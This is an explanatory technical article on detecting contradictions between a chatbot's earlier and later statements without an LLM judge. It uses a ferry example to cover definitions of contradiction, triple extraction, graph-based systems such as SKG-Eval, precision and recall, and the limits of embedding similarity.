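# Detecting contradictions between a model's earlier and later statements in a dialogue without an LLM judge

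## What counts as a contradiction between two turns

Contradiction detection in dialogue means finding statements by the same speaker in one conversation that conflict with each other. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) can contradict something it said twenty messages earlier, with nothing in the later reply to warn the reader. Developers often check for this by having a second LLM judge the conversation. A more mechanical method extracts the facts from each reply, finds earlier facts on the same matter and compares them by fixed rules. Both methods require a definition of contradiction, and existing definitions differ somewhat.

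A turn here means one user message and the model's reply. In the early turns of an invented conversation about a ferry, the user plans a day trip and the model says "The crossing takes 40 minutes", "Dogs are allowed on board" and "Booking early lowers the fare". Later the user returns to the same points, and the model says "The crossing takes 55 minutes", "Dogs are not allowed on board" and "Booking early raises the fare".

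The two answers about dogs form a direct contradiction, in which a later statement denies what an earlier one asserted. The change from 40 to 55 minutes is a value substitution, in which a later statement gives a different number, date or name for a fact already stated. The answers about the fare show a reversed relation, in which a later statement turns a relation into its opposite. Swapping who does what to whom has the same effect, as when "The Aurora tows the Borealis" becomes "The Borealis tows the Aurora". These terms are close to those used for *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a system that scores conversations by storing their facts in a graph. Shil and Samui define direct contradiction more widely, as any conflict with an earlier fact about the same subject or attribute, which, read literally, includes the changed crossing time. Keeping the term for outright denial is tidier, because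 a program needs one check to detect a "not" and another to detect a new figure.

### A strict definition and a looser one

On the strict definition, two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, take this over for conversations and reserve "self-contradiction" for conflicts within one speaker's utterances. Their example is a chatbot that first explains that it cannot eat spicy food and later claims to eat it every day. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, put the condition in symbols. A statement T contradicts a statement H when

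T ⊨ ¬H

which means that every situation in which T is true is one in which H is false.

The idea comes from Aristotle, who held that the same thing cannot both hold and fail to hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contradiction*, 2006). He also distinguished contradictories from contraries. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both all black and all white, but it may be neither. The two crossing times are contraries, since the ferry may take 47 minutes. The two claims about the fare are also contraries, since booking early may not change it. Even the two sweeping answers about dogs are both false if the operator takes small dogs and refuses large ones. Finding a conflict therefore shows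 that at least one statement is wrong, but not that the other is right.

Strict logic can seldom establish that two ordinary sentences contradict each other, because they leave so much unsaid. An assistant that gives a ferry's crossing time as 40 minutes and later as 55 could be right both times, if the crossing takes 40 minutes with the tide and 55 against it. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) therefore uses a looser test, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". By this test, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. De Marneffe's later dissertation, *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, defends this definition as a better fit with people's intuitions. One of its examples concerns two reports about a factory where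 police defused rockets. According to the first, 100 people were working inside; according to the second, 100 people were injured. Both could be true, but a reader who understands the reports infers that they conflict.

The looser definition seems better for judging a chatbot, because a user who gets two conflicting answers will not look for unusual circumstances in which both could be true. But the definition doesn't put a number on "extremely unlikely", so the boundary depends on human judgement, and a program has to use its own rule or threshold instead.

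De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning also sorted contradictions by what reveals them. The table illustrates their seven types with sentences about the ferry, and the last four examples are new.

| Type | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Booking early lowers the fare | Booking early raises the fare |
| Negation | Dogs are allowed on board | Dogs are not allowed on board |
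| Number or date | The crossing takes 40 minutes | The crossing takes 55 minutes |
| Factive or modal wording | The operator forgot to renew its licence | The operator renewed its licence |
| Structure | The Aurora replaced the Borealis | The Borealis replaced the Aurora |
| Lexical contrast | The crew turns away latecomers | Passengers who arrive late still get on board |
| World knowledge | The ferry runs only at weekends | Pupils take the ferry to school every day |

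De Marneffe and colleagues considered antonymy, negation and mismatched numbers comparatively easy to detect. Direct contradiction, value substitution and reversed relation cover these cases, along with the swapped roles listed under structure. That scheme has no separate categories for factive wording (phrases such as "forgot to", which imply that something did or did not happen), lexical contrast or world knowledge. A program can search for a "not", a changed figure or a pair of opposites from a list, but it would need more than a short list to recognize that turning latecomers away conflicts with letting them on.

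Whether the definition is strict or loose, it works only if the two statements concern the same thing at the same time. If the second answer about the crossing referred to the night boat on another route, the first answer would imply nothing about it, and the two boats could plausibly take different times. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its working definition for single replies, which requires incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion, "under the same conditions", with the conflict left unresolved. Shared names are a common source of false contradictions. Ritter and colleagues give the example of two different men named John Smith, one born in 1997 and the other in 1883.

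### Near misses

If the assistant's later answer had been "The crossing takes 55 minutes in winter", most readers would take the earlier 40 minutes as the usual figure and 55 as an exception, so the two statements would not contradict each other. A user who had planned a January trip around the first answer could still fairly complain that it was incomplete. But if the assistant had first written "40 minutes all year round", they would contradict each other. A program that drops phrases like "in winter" and "all year round" when it stores facts will misjudge such cases.

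Now suppose the assistant writes that the ferry carries cars and, two turns later, that it carries bicycles. Subject and relation match and the objects differ, exactly as with the crossing times, but nothing is amiss, because a ferry can carry both. Ritter and colleagues make the same point with Mozart, who could visit Salzburg and Vienna but could be born in only one of them. "Was born in" is what they call a functional relation, one that gives each subject a single object:

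∀x, y₁, y₂: R(x, y₁) ∧ R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

Shil and Samui make a similar distinction, labelling each stored fact "exclusive" if it can have only one value and "additive" if it can have several. The label depends on the whole claim as much as on the verb, since "It carries only cars" conflicts with "It carries bicycles".

Even when a relation is single-valued, a second object often doesn't contradict the first. Ritter and colleagues took facts that an extraction program had drawn from 117 million web pages, picked out relations that looked functional, and collected cases where one subject had several objects. Most of the pairs were consistent. Salzburg is in Austria, so Mozart was born in both; renal failure is kidney failure; and a person can be born in a city and also in a year. In the ferry example, "two-thirds of an hour" does not contradict "40 minutes", and a boat that leaves from the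 harbour may also leave from the north pier.

Experts disagree about whether adding a hedge counts as a contradiction. If the assistant first says "Booking early lowers the fare" and later says "Booking early may lower the fare", the second claim is weaker than the first but compatible with it, so neither definition makes this a contradiction. Yet *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026), a program that generates test conversations with one planted fault, describes self-contradiction as a later turn that contradicts an earlier correct claim "by shifting a qualifier or reframing". Some shifts of qualifier do produce incompatible claims, such as from "always" to "sometimes not", while others only show that the speaker has become less sure. Counting the second kind measures steadiness, which may well be worth measuring, but a detector built to find incompatible facts should not be penalized for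 ignoring an added "may".

The remaining near miss runs the other way: it looks harmless on the page and is a conflict. A speaker says "I am vegetarian" and later "I loved the steak". The sentences share no subject matter that a word-by-word comparison would pick up, and there is no negation. Ritter and colleagues treat such pairs as consistent by themselves and contradictory once a body of background knowledge K comes in:

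((K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H) ∨ ((K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T)

Even for these two short sentences, K has to contain at least that vegetarians do not eat meat, that steak is meat, and that people who loved a dish generally ate it. It also has to account for timing, because the speaker may have eaten the steak before becoming vegetarian, and for meatless dishes called steak, such as cauliflower steak.

### Why an earlier statement still counts

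The philosopher Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) offers a way to explain why an assistant should answer for something it wrote twenty messages ago. It treats a conversation as a kind of game with rules. According to course notes from McMaster University, some rules in Hamblin's games govern what a speaker may say next, while others maintain a commitment store, a running record of what each speaker is committed to at each turn. Past assertions bind the speaker until the speaker withdraws them. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993) stresses that this record is a public persona, which listeners reconstruct from what a person says and does, and that it need not match the person's state of mind. This makes the idea convenient for language models, because a chatbot's replies are on the record even if we leave open whether it believes anything about ferries.

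Simple rules can track which claims are in a speaker's store. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), an assertion adds its content to the speaker's store and a "retract" move removes it. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 political debates among people and language models on the same principle. A claim adds a proposition, a retraction removes it, and a concession adds the opponent's claim to the conceding speaker's store. In the ferry dialogue, the assistant contradicts itself because it says "The crossing takes 55 minutes" while "40 minutes" is still in its store. If it had written "I gave you the wrong figure earlier, it takes 55 minutes", that would have removed the old entry first. Such an open change is a revision, and recognising one in free text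 is a separate problem.

In *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, Krabbe (1990) asks how far rules of this kind can extend. A rule can easily forbid a speaker to state not-P without first retracting P. Further rules can forbid asserting P and Q together with "neither P nor Q", and so on through less obvious cases, but the list has to stop somewhere. No program can correctly decide whether every possible set of statements is consistent in a language as rich as predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". This limit does not affect a program that compares two short facts about one crossing.

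People also hold commitments they never put into words. Walton calls these the dark side of the commitment store, and Krabbe borrows his example of George, a socialist who is tired of postal strikes and proposes selling the Post Office to private enterprise. The proposal conflicts with what a socialist can be presumed to accept, though not with anything George has said, and the conflict comes out only when a friend presses the point. The vegetarian with the steak is a similar case. A detector that stores only explicit statements will miss both conflicts.

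### Faults that are something else

A self-contradiction is a conflict between two statements by the same speaker, unlike a factual error, which is a conflict between a statement and the world. If the ferry takes 50 minutes and the assistant answers "40 minutes" every time, the answer is wrong but consistent, and a contradiction detector should not flag it. Partly because the two faults often occur together, Tang and colleagues leave general factual error out of their list of conversational failures. When an assistant asserts something in turn 2 and contradicts it in turn 5, they classify this as self-contradiction.

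Topic drift can occur without incompatible claims. A user asks about the ferry, and the assistant moves on to hotels and then to the history of the harbour, with every sentence true. Shil and Samui list topic drift, replies that miss the user's question, and the silent forgetting of earlier constraints separately from the three conflict types. Forgetting is the easiest of these to confuse with contradiction. If a user asks at the start for prices in euros and later gets them in dollars, the assistant has broken an instruction but has not denied any of its own assertions.

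Disagreement between the user and the assistant also doesn't count as a contradiction, because each speaker has a separate store of commitments. If the user writes "I read that it takes 55 minutes" and the assistant maintains that it takes 40, neither has contradicted itself. A program that pools all the statements in the transcript without recording who made them will wrongly flag this as a contradiction.

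### Judges, and how to score a detector

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a conversation or decide whether it contains a fault. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which gives the judge the whole dialogue and a fixed list of faults, with separate entries for contradiction, topic drift and unsupported content. The judge must pick the most harmful fault, name any others, and cite one to four pieces of evidence by turn. This method needs no hand-written rules about dogs or fares, and a capable model already has general knowledge, such as what vegetarians eat. But Tang and colleagues point out that a judge can prefer the right conversation while blaming the wrong turn. Shil and Samui add that verdicts vary from run to run, that judges miss conflicts in paraphrases and numbers, and that nobody can check whether the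 judge kept track of the earlier turns. Shil and Samui are arguing for a rival method, which still uses a language model to extract the facts, though not to compare them. The case for avoiding a judge is strongest when a decision must be repeatable and traceable to two particular sentences.

Two measures serve to compare detectors of any kind. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real contradictions, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags. Suppose a set of conversations contains 10 real contradictions, and a detector raises 8 flags, of which 6 are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

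F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This makes it harder for a detector to score well by flagging everything. A detector that flags all of 100 pairs when only 10 are contradictory has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. In *VISTA* (2025), a small language model acting as judge showed a similar pattern, with 94.4% recall and 51.9% precision on dialogue contradictions, apparently because it labelled most turns contradictory.

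Precision also depends on how common contradictions are. If a detector catches 90% of real contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs, then on a test set with 1,000 pairs of each kind it raises 900 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 0.95. With 10 contradictory pairs and 1,000 harmless ones, it raises 9 correct flags and 50 false ones, and precision falls to 0.15. Ritter and colleagues found that genuine contradictions are quite rare in web text. If the same is true of long conversations, a detector that scores well on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms in use.

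## Extracting facts that can be compared

Suppose the assistant's second answer about the crossing had been "You'll be across in 55 minutes". This conflicts with "The crossing takes 40 minutes", but the two sentences share only the word "minutes", so a program needs to put both in the same form before it can compare them by rule. The usual choice is a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (crossing, takes, 40 minutes). An extractor is the program or model that turns the text of a turn into triples. If it turns the second answer into (crossing, takes, 55 minutes), a simple rule can detect the conflict, because the subject and relation match but the object differs. If it produces (you, will be across in, 55 minutes), the program will probably miss the conflict.

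### From a reply to triples

SKG-Eval, the system by Shil and Samui, uses a language model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, to extract triples. Ordinary code compares the triples, so the model does not judge contradictions, but a parsing mistake can still lead to a wrong verdict.

In the prompt, Shil and Samui instruct the model to extract only facts that the text states outright. The model should keep relations short, preserve negations, numbers and comparisons, and give every claim its own triple. It returns a JSON list. Besides the subject, relation and object, each entry contains a type for the subject and one for the object (person, event, number and so on), an importance score and three labels. The attribute label records which aspect of the subject the fact describes: a definition, effect, property, comparison, requirement, quantity or negation. The relation type separates plain assertions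 and denials from diagnoses, solutions and elaborations. The property type marks a fact as exclusive or additive.

The system's formal description also gives every triple an intent (statement, advice or hypothetical). This would distinguish "If the wind picks up, the crossing takes 55 minutes" from an unconditional claim that it takes 40 minutes. But the prompt Shil and Samui provide has no field for intent, so it is unclear where the label comes from.

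For the ferry dialogue, the extractor might produce the triples below. The labels are one reasonable reading of the prompt.

| Statement | Subject | Relation | Object | Attribute | Property type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crossing takes 40 minutes | crossing | takes | 40 minutes | quantity | exclusive |
| Dogs are allowed on board | dogs | are allowed | on board | property | additive |
| Booking early lowers the fare | booking early | lowers | fare | effect | additive |
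| The crossing takes 55 minutes | crossing | takes | 55 minutes | quantity | exclusive |
| Dogs are not allowed on board | dogs | are not allowed | on board | negation | additive |
| Booking early raises the fare | booking early | raises | fare | effect | additive |

Each later triple differs from its earlier partner in one part, the object for the crossing and the relation for the dogs and the fare.

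The dog example also shows a problem with the labels. Shil and Samui write that the system compares only facts with matching attributes and intents. But "negation" is an attribute, and each triple gets exactly one, so a fact and its denial can easily end up with different attributes. If the program followed the rule literally, it would not compare the two statements about dogs. It probably does compare them, because the published list of checks includes one for intent and none for attribute. The attribute labels seem to help overall. When Shil and Samui removed them, the correlation between the system's scores and human ratings of long conversations fell from 0.74 to 0.69.

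### A graph that remembers when

SKG-Eval stores the triples in a graph. Each subject or object becomes a node, and each fact becomes an edge, a link from subject to object that carries the relation, the labels and the turn number. New edges don't overwrite old ones, so if the two answers about the crossing came in turns 2 and 9, the node "crossing" has one "takes" edge to "40 minutes", marked turn 2, and another to "55 minutes", marked turn 9. At each turn the program compares the new edges with the older edges at the same nodes, so it doesn't have to go through the whole conversation again.

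If a turn's overall quality score falls below 0.40, the program quarantines everything the turn added and leaves it out of later comparisons. A strong contradiction caps the score at exactly 0.40, so an otherwise good reply is not quarantined for contradicting an earlier one. The program therefore keeps both crossing times, and if the assistant says "40 minutes" again in turn 12, the program can flag a conflict with the 55 minutes from turn 9.

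The edges have no field for the speaker. Shil and Samui describe running the extractor on the assistant's reply, but in one of their examples the graph includes a coffee brand's slogan that only the user had mentioned. If users' claims enter the graph, the program can flag a disagreement between user and assistant as a self-contradiction. Adding the speaker to each edge would easily fix this.

The program connects two facts to the same node only if it matches their subjects. It first puts names in lower case and trims spaces, then compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. If a new subject has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with an existing node, the program merges the two. If the similarity is above 0.50 but below 0.80, the program creates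 a separate node and adds a looser link to mark the two as related.

If the assistant writes "the ferry crossing" in turn 9, the program merges that phrase with "crossing" only if the two score at least 0.80 against each other. Otherwise, the two durations sit on separate nodes and the program never compares them. Removing merging from SKG-Eval lowered its correlation with human ratings from 0.74 to 0.67. Only replacing the contradiction rules with a trained classifier lowered it further, to 0.65.

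Shil and Samui don't apply the threshold consistently in their examples. They give "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" a similarity of 0.88, well above 0.80, so their stated rule would merge the two terms. Instead, they keep them as separate nodes with a loose link, which may be better because the terms differ in meaning.

### How often extractors go wrong

Rule-based open information extraction (OpenIE) is the older alternative. It finds triples by grammatical patterns, for example by taking the noun phrase before a verb as the subject and the one after it as the object, so it easily handles sentences like "Booking early lowers the fare". It needs no fixed list of relations, takes little compute, and gives the same output every time. But it keeps the sentence's wording, so "takes", "lasts" and "will get you across in" become three different relations. It also doesn't provide SKG-Eval's labels,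 so a developer would need another way to tell exclusive facts from additive ones.

Researchers measure the errors of either kind of extractor by comparing its triples with a reference set written by people. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* gives a strict version of this test, in which two triples match only if all three parts are the same after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Precision and recall are then based on matching triples instead of contradictions.

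Suppose the reference set holds the three early ferry facts. An extractor returns the first two correctly, along with (early booking, reduces, fare) and the unsupported (trip, is, easy). Two of its four triples match, so its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 0.67. The fare triple has the right meaning but counts as an error because its wording differs from the reference. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) therefore adds a fuzzy version of the scoring that gives partial credit for similar spelling.

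*LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) compared a small open language model, Mistral 7B, with OpenIE on engineering standards. Mistral often had higher precision. Its recall was comparable on the stricter reference sets when a match required an embedding similarity above 0.5, but lower on another set. The paper reports results as curves over similarity thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90, so neither method has a single error rate. Precision and recall generally fell when whole triples had to match instead of single nodes, because a mistake in any of the three parts prevents the triple from matching.

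Larger models still make many mistakes when the material is hard. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached 94.8% precision and 86.9% recall on tasks that required assembling a set of items from scientific papers. When it worked paper by paper, precision fell to 60.5%, below recall, which fell to 72.5%. Google's Gemma 4 showed the same reversal, with precision falling from 95.4% to 65.6% and recall from 81.1% to 71.2%. So the way a developer divides up the text can change the main error from leaving facts out to reporting too many. SKG-Eval also works in pieces, one turn at a time, though a chat reply is much shorter and simpler than a paper.

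*D-SMART* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more optimistic results, about 95% accuracy for a pipeline that combines trained parsers with fixed conversion steps. The pipeline's input is easier than raw dialogue because a language model has already condensed each turn into a plain statement.

Detecting a contradiction requires extracting both facts correctly, so these rates apply twice. If an extractor gets 95% of facts right and its errors are independent, it gets both sides of a contradiction right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). At a recall of 72.5%, this falls to 53%. No comparison rule can recover the contradictions lost during extraction.

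### Relations that allow one object

Even with perfect triples, a program needs information about which relations are single-valued, meaning they allow only one correct object at a time. Systems get this information in different ways.

Ritter and colleagues' algorithm learns from text which phrases denote single-valued relations, in any subject area and with high precision. The program also has to recognize when different-looking objects are compatible, as with Mozart's two birthplaces.

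SKG-Eval's extractor labels each triple as exclusive or additive as it extracts it. This handles relations that weren't listed in advance, and the model can use the whole claim, including words like "only" in "carries only cars". But it labels each triple separately, so the labels can be inconsistent. If it labels "leaves from the harbour" exclusive in turn 2 and "leaves from the quarry" additive in turn 9, the check for conflicting exclusive facts doesn't run, because it requires both triples to be labelled exclusive.

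A fixed list avoids this inconsistency but misses anything not on it. An experiment with a commercial product shows how easily it can miss facts, and how well comparison works once extraction is done.

### A test with ready-made triples

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, their own service for storing memories shared by teams of AI agents. They prepared 100 facts about invented services, such as which region a billing service runs in. For each fact, they submitted two conflicting entries, one after the other in one run and simultaneously in another, for a total of 200 runs and 400 attempted writes. The two entries had the same subject and relation but different objects. Each came with its triple already written, so extraction errors could not affect the result.

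MemClaw accepted both entries in 90 runs, and in all of them it marked the older fact as outdated and linked the newer one to it within about six seconds. But over all 200 runs, it caught only 98 conflicts (49%).

To avoid storing duplicates, MemClaw rejects new text that is too similar to text it already holds. This filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes, and MemClaw never checked them for contradictions because it runs that check only after storing an entry. The filter is especially likely to reject contradictions because they often repeat the earlier sentence almost word for word. For example, "The crossing takes 55 minutes" differs from the earlier statement by a single number.

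Judging by the counts, this was only part of the problem. MemClaw accepted 194 writes, 180 of them in the 90 complete runs. That leaves 14 runs with one accepted entry and 96 with none. In those 96 runs, MemClaw stored neither entry, so it can't have rejected one for duplicating the other. It probably rejected many of them as duplicates of text from elsewhere in the test. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that their generated sentences lacked variety and that they cannot cleanly separate the two causes. The 49% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the filter would hide contradictions in ordinary use.

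The total of 98 exceeds 90 because the two runs stored conflicting entries for four facts, one entry per run, and both runs are counted. Four repetitions of the whole experiment gave totals between 96 and 100.

The perfect score on complete runs is good evidence that comparison is reliable when subjects and relations match exactly. But every pair in the test was a real conflict, so the test measures recall but not the false alarm rate. The test also supplied the triples, whereas in a real conversation a detector has to extract them from the dialogue, which is the hard part.

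An earlier version of the experiment recorded no detections, for two reasons. Margalit and colleagues looked for the result before the check had finished, and they used the relation name "deployment_region", which MemClaw did not treat as single-valued, so it skipped the check without warning. Skipping is a sensible default because a second object for an unfamiliar relation may be an addition rather than a contradiction, and flagging every such case would produce many false alarms. But "deployment_region" means much the same as "region", which MemClaw does treat as single-valued, and the check ran once the experiment used names like that. A system with a fixed list of single-valued relations should at least report which relations it skipped, so that a developer can tell "no conflict" from "not checked".

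Margalit and colleagues suggest running the contradiction check before the filter whenever an entry includes a triple, or making the filter more lenient for such entries. SKG-Eval avoids the problem by merging subjects and keeping the separate facts about them.

### Triples without fixed rules

Some systems, such as Lei and colleagues' D-SMART, extract triples but leave the comparison to a language model. D-SMART gives a chatbot a structured memory to keep it consistent. Its parsers convert a condensed dialogue turn into triples, then a language model is given the old and new facts and asked which old ones conflict. The program deletes those and adds the new facts. The prompt lists spouse, birth date and passport number as examples of single-valued relations, and children, hobbies and employers as examples of relations with several values. Unlike MemClaw's list, these are only examples, and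 the model can extend them to relations the prompt doesn't list.

*MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to documents. A program picks out stored facts that resemble a new one, and a language model sorts any conflicts into three kinds. Two birth years for Newton, 1643 and 1645, are mutually exclusive. Two facts that name different presidents of the United States form a temporal conflict, which dates can resolve. Two facts that give a person's birthplace as Shanghai and as China differ only in granularity and are usually compatible. A further model call uses the source passages to discard a fact, add a date or make the relation more specific. Without this step, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, fell from 69.40% to 66.95%.

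Rules that look for one subject with two objects miss the conflict between (Trump, president, USA) and (Biden, president, USA), where the subjects differ and the object is the same. SKG-Eval would compare these facts because they share a node, but none of its rules applies when the relation and the object are identical. It would also miss the conflict between "The Aurora is the fastest boat" and "The Borealis is the fastest boat". A language model can handle such cases, and it can identify Shanghai as part of China without a list of places. But D-SMART and MemGraphRAG then rely on a model to judge what conflicts, so neither is a judge-free detector.

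### Where extraction fails

Shil and Samui attribute most of SKG-Eval's observed failures to extraction, especially fragmented facts and uncertain subject names. They give no error rate for the extractor, so readers have to infer its weaknesses from the paper's examples and rules.

Pronouns are a weak point. If the assistant writes "It takes 55 minutes" in turn 9, the extractor has to identify "it" from that turn alone, because the prompt includes nothing earlier. The prompt instructs the model to keep subjects consistent across turns but doesn't include the names it used before. If "it" remains as the subject, the program probably ignores the node, since it has a blocklist of empty words such as "I", "you", "this" and "thing". Ignoring the node is the lesser mistake, because without the blocklist, "It takes 55 minutes" about the crossing and "It takes 10 minutes" about the walk to the pier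 would look like two durations for the same thing.

The blocklist can also prevent useful comparisons. In one of Shil and Samui's test conversations, a speaker says "I own 3 dogs" and later "I own 1 dog". The only node these facts share is "I", which is blocked, so the program could compare them only if the extractor had renamed "I" to something like "the speaker". Short answers are even harder to handle. When a user asks "Are dogs allowed?" and the assistant replies "No", the reply alone contains no fact to extract. D-SMART's condensing step combines the question and answer into a full statement, but this requires another model call, which may drop or distort a detail.

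Splitting a sentence into separate facts can change what it claims. "Passengers with both a dog and a car must use the lower deck" is one rule about one group. An extractor that splits it into (passengers with a dog, must use, lower deck) and (passengers with a car, must use, lower deck) creates two broader rules that the assistant never stated. If the assistant later says that foot passengers with dogs may sit upstairs, it appears to contradict the first of these rules. Splitting too little also makes comparison harder, because a long object such as "40 minutes and costs 12 euros" is hard to match with any other. *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) tests a separate step that breaks text into single claims before extraction. In preliminary trials, some of these claims still contained more than one fact, so the method splits them again, but it has not yet been compared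 with and without the repeated splitting.

Qualifiers such as "in winter" are easy to lose because a triple has no field for them. The turn number on an edge records when the assistant stated a fact, not when the fact holds. Even if the object keeps the phrase, as in "55 minutes in winter", a rule that compares only the numbers will still find that 40 and 55 differ. SKG-Eval may also remove qualifiers on purpose. Shil and Samui describe rules that strip locations and possessives from subjects so that different phrasings match. This helps when "your ticket" and "the ticket" are the same thing, but it also merges Anna's ticket with Ben's, and the crossings from two different harbours. A safer design would store conditions in a separate field and compare two facts only where their conditions overlap.

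Merging by similarity can produce the same error even when the extractor names the subjects correctly. Suppose an assistant correctly explains that type 1 diabetes requires insulin and later that type 2 diabetes often does not. If the two names reach a similarity of 0.80, which is likely because they differ by only one character, SKG-Eval stores both facts under type 1. The graph then contains the claims that type 1 diabetes requires insulin and that it often does not, so the program can flag a direct contradiction in an accurate answer.

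A higher threshold would make this less likely, but it would also separate "crossing" from "ferry crossing", which would hide real conflicts. A developer could instead forbid merging when two names contain different numbers. That would keep the two kinds of diabetes separate, as well as pier 1 and pier 2, but it would still allow the morning crossing to be merged with the evening crossing.

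## What embedding similarity can and cannot show

Suppose an assistant has answered forty questions about a ferry and then writes "The crossing takes 55 minutes". To detect a contradiction, a program has to find the earlier statement about the crossing time and decide whether the two statements agree. Embeddings work well for finding the earlier statement. But a high similarity score often doesn't mean that two statements agree, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and barely change its embedding. Some developers assume it does and use the score to decide, so their programs can miss contradictions.

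### How the score works

An embedding usually has several hundred or several thousand numbers, and training adjusts the embedding model so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the two lists multiplied position by position and summed. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

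Imagine a model that gives each text only two numbers:

- "The crossing takes 40 minutes" = (3, 4)
- "The crossing takes 55 minutes" = (4, 3)
- "Dogs are allowed on board" = (4, −3)

All three lists have length 5. The two statements about crossing times score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, while the first of these and the statement about dogs score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. The numbers are invented, but real models also give contradictory sentences very high scores when they share a topic and most of their words.

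In practice, embedding similarity scores seldom fall to 0, and their range depends on the model. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. Most models scored them between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the E5 family scored them between 0.6 and 1. The meaning of a threshold, such as the 0.80 that SKG-Eval uses to merge subjects, therefore depends on the model, and a developer who switches models has to set it again.

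### Searching and deciding

*CLASH* (2026), a system that looks for contradictions in policy documents, uses similarity search to reduce the number of pairs it must check. Its collection has 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million possible pairs. For each clause, the program retrieves the 25 others with the highest cosine similarity. Removing duplicates leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total, and a later stage decides which of these are contradictions. Each irrelevant pair adds only one comparison to that stage, so the search can include many of them.

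The search gets harder when many stored facts resemble each other. If an assistant has listed thirty sailings with their times, all thirty sentences will have similar embeddings, and the right one may not rank first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) proposes measuring how similar the retrieved facts are to each other and switching to exact matching on a key when they are too similar. With triples, the subject and relation can serve as that key.

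There is a general argument against using cosine similarity to decide whether two statements contradict each other. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *SparseCL* that two texts very similar to a third must also be similar to each other, but two texts that contradict a third need not contradict each other. "The crossing takes 40 minutes" and "It's a 40-minute crossing" both contradict "The crossing takes 55 minutes", but they agree with each other. If a high score meant contradiction, both would need a high score against the third sentence. If those scores were 0.95, the two sentences would have to score at least 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805 against each other, and could be wrongly marked as contradictory. A low score can't mean contradiction either, since unrelated sentences also score low.

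Despite this argument, paraphrases might reliably score a little higher than contradictions among sentences on the same topic, say 0.99 against 0.95. A threshold could then separate them, but experiments are needed to show whether this difference exists.

### One word or a whole new sentence

In individual examples, embedding similarity can be higher for a negated sentence than for a harmless rewording. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, tested a long sentence about grants with SONAR, a model that embeds whole sentences. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This isn't a perfect example of a contradiction, because funding that may be available also may not be.

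Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of the nine models rated the negation as more similar to the original, and one rated both the same. Over a larger set of close paraphrases, though, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. The polar bear sentence was an unusually hard case, so on its own it makes the models look worse than they are.

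Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces this kind of misjudgement to the way people write test examples. Writers usually reverse a sentence by adding or swapping one word, but they replace nearly all the words when they restate it. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Dogs are allowed on board" and "Dogs are not allowed on board" have an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06.

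A test set made this way cannot separate wording from meaning. Frias therefore built one with four variants of every original sentence, so that each meaning appears in both close and distant wording. For "Dogs are allowed on board", the variants might be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Dogs are permitted on board | You can bring your pet onto the ferry |
| Opposite meaning | Dogs are not allowed on board | You'll have to leave your pet at home |

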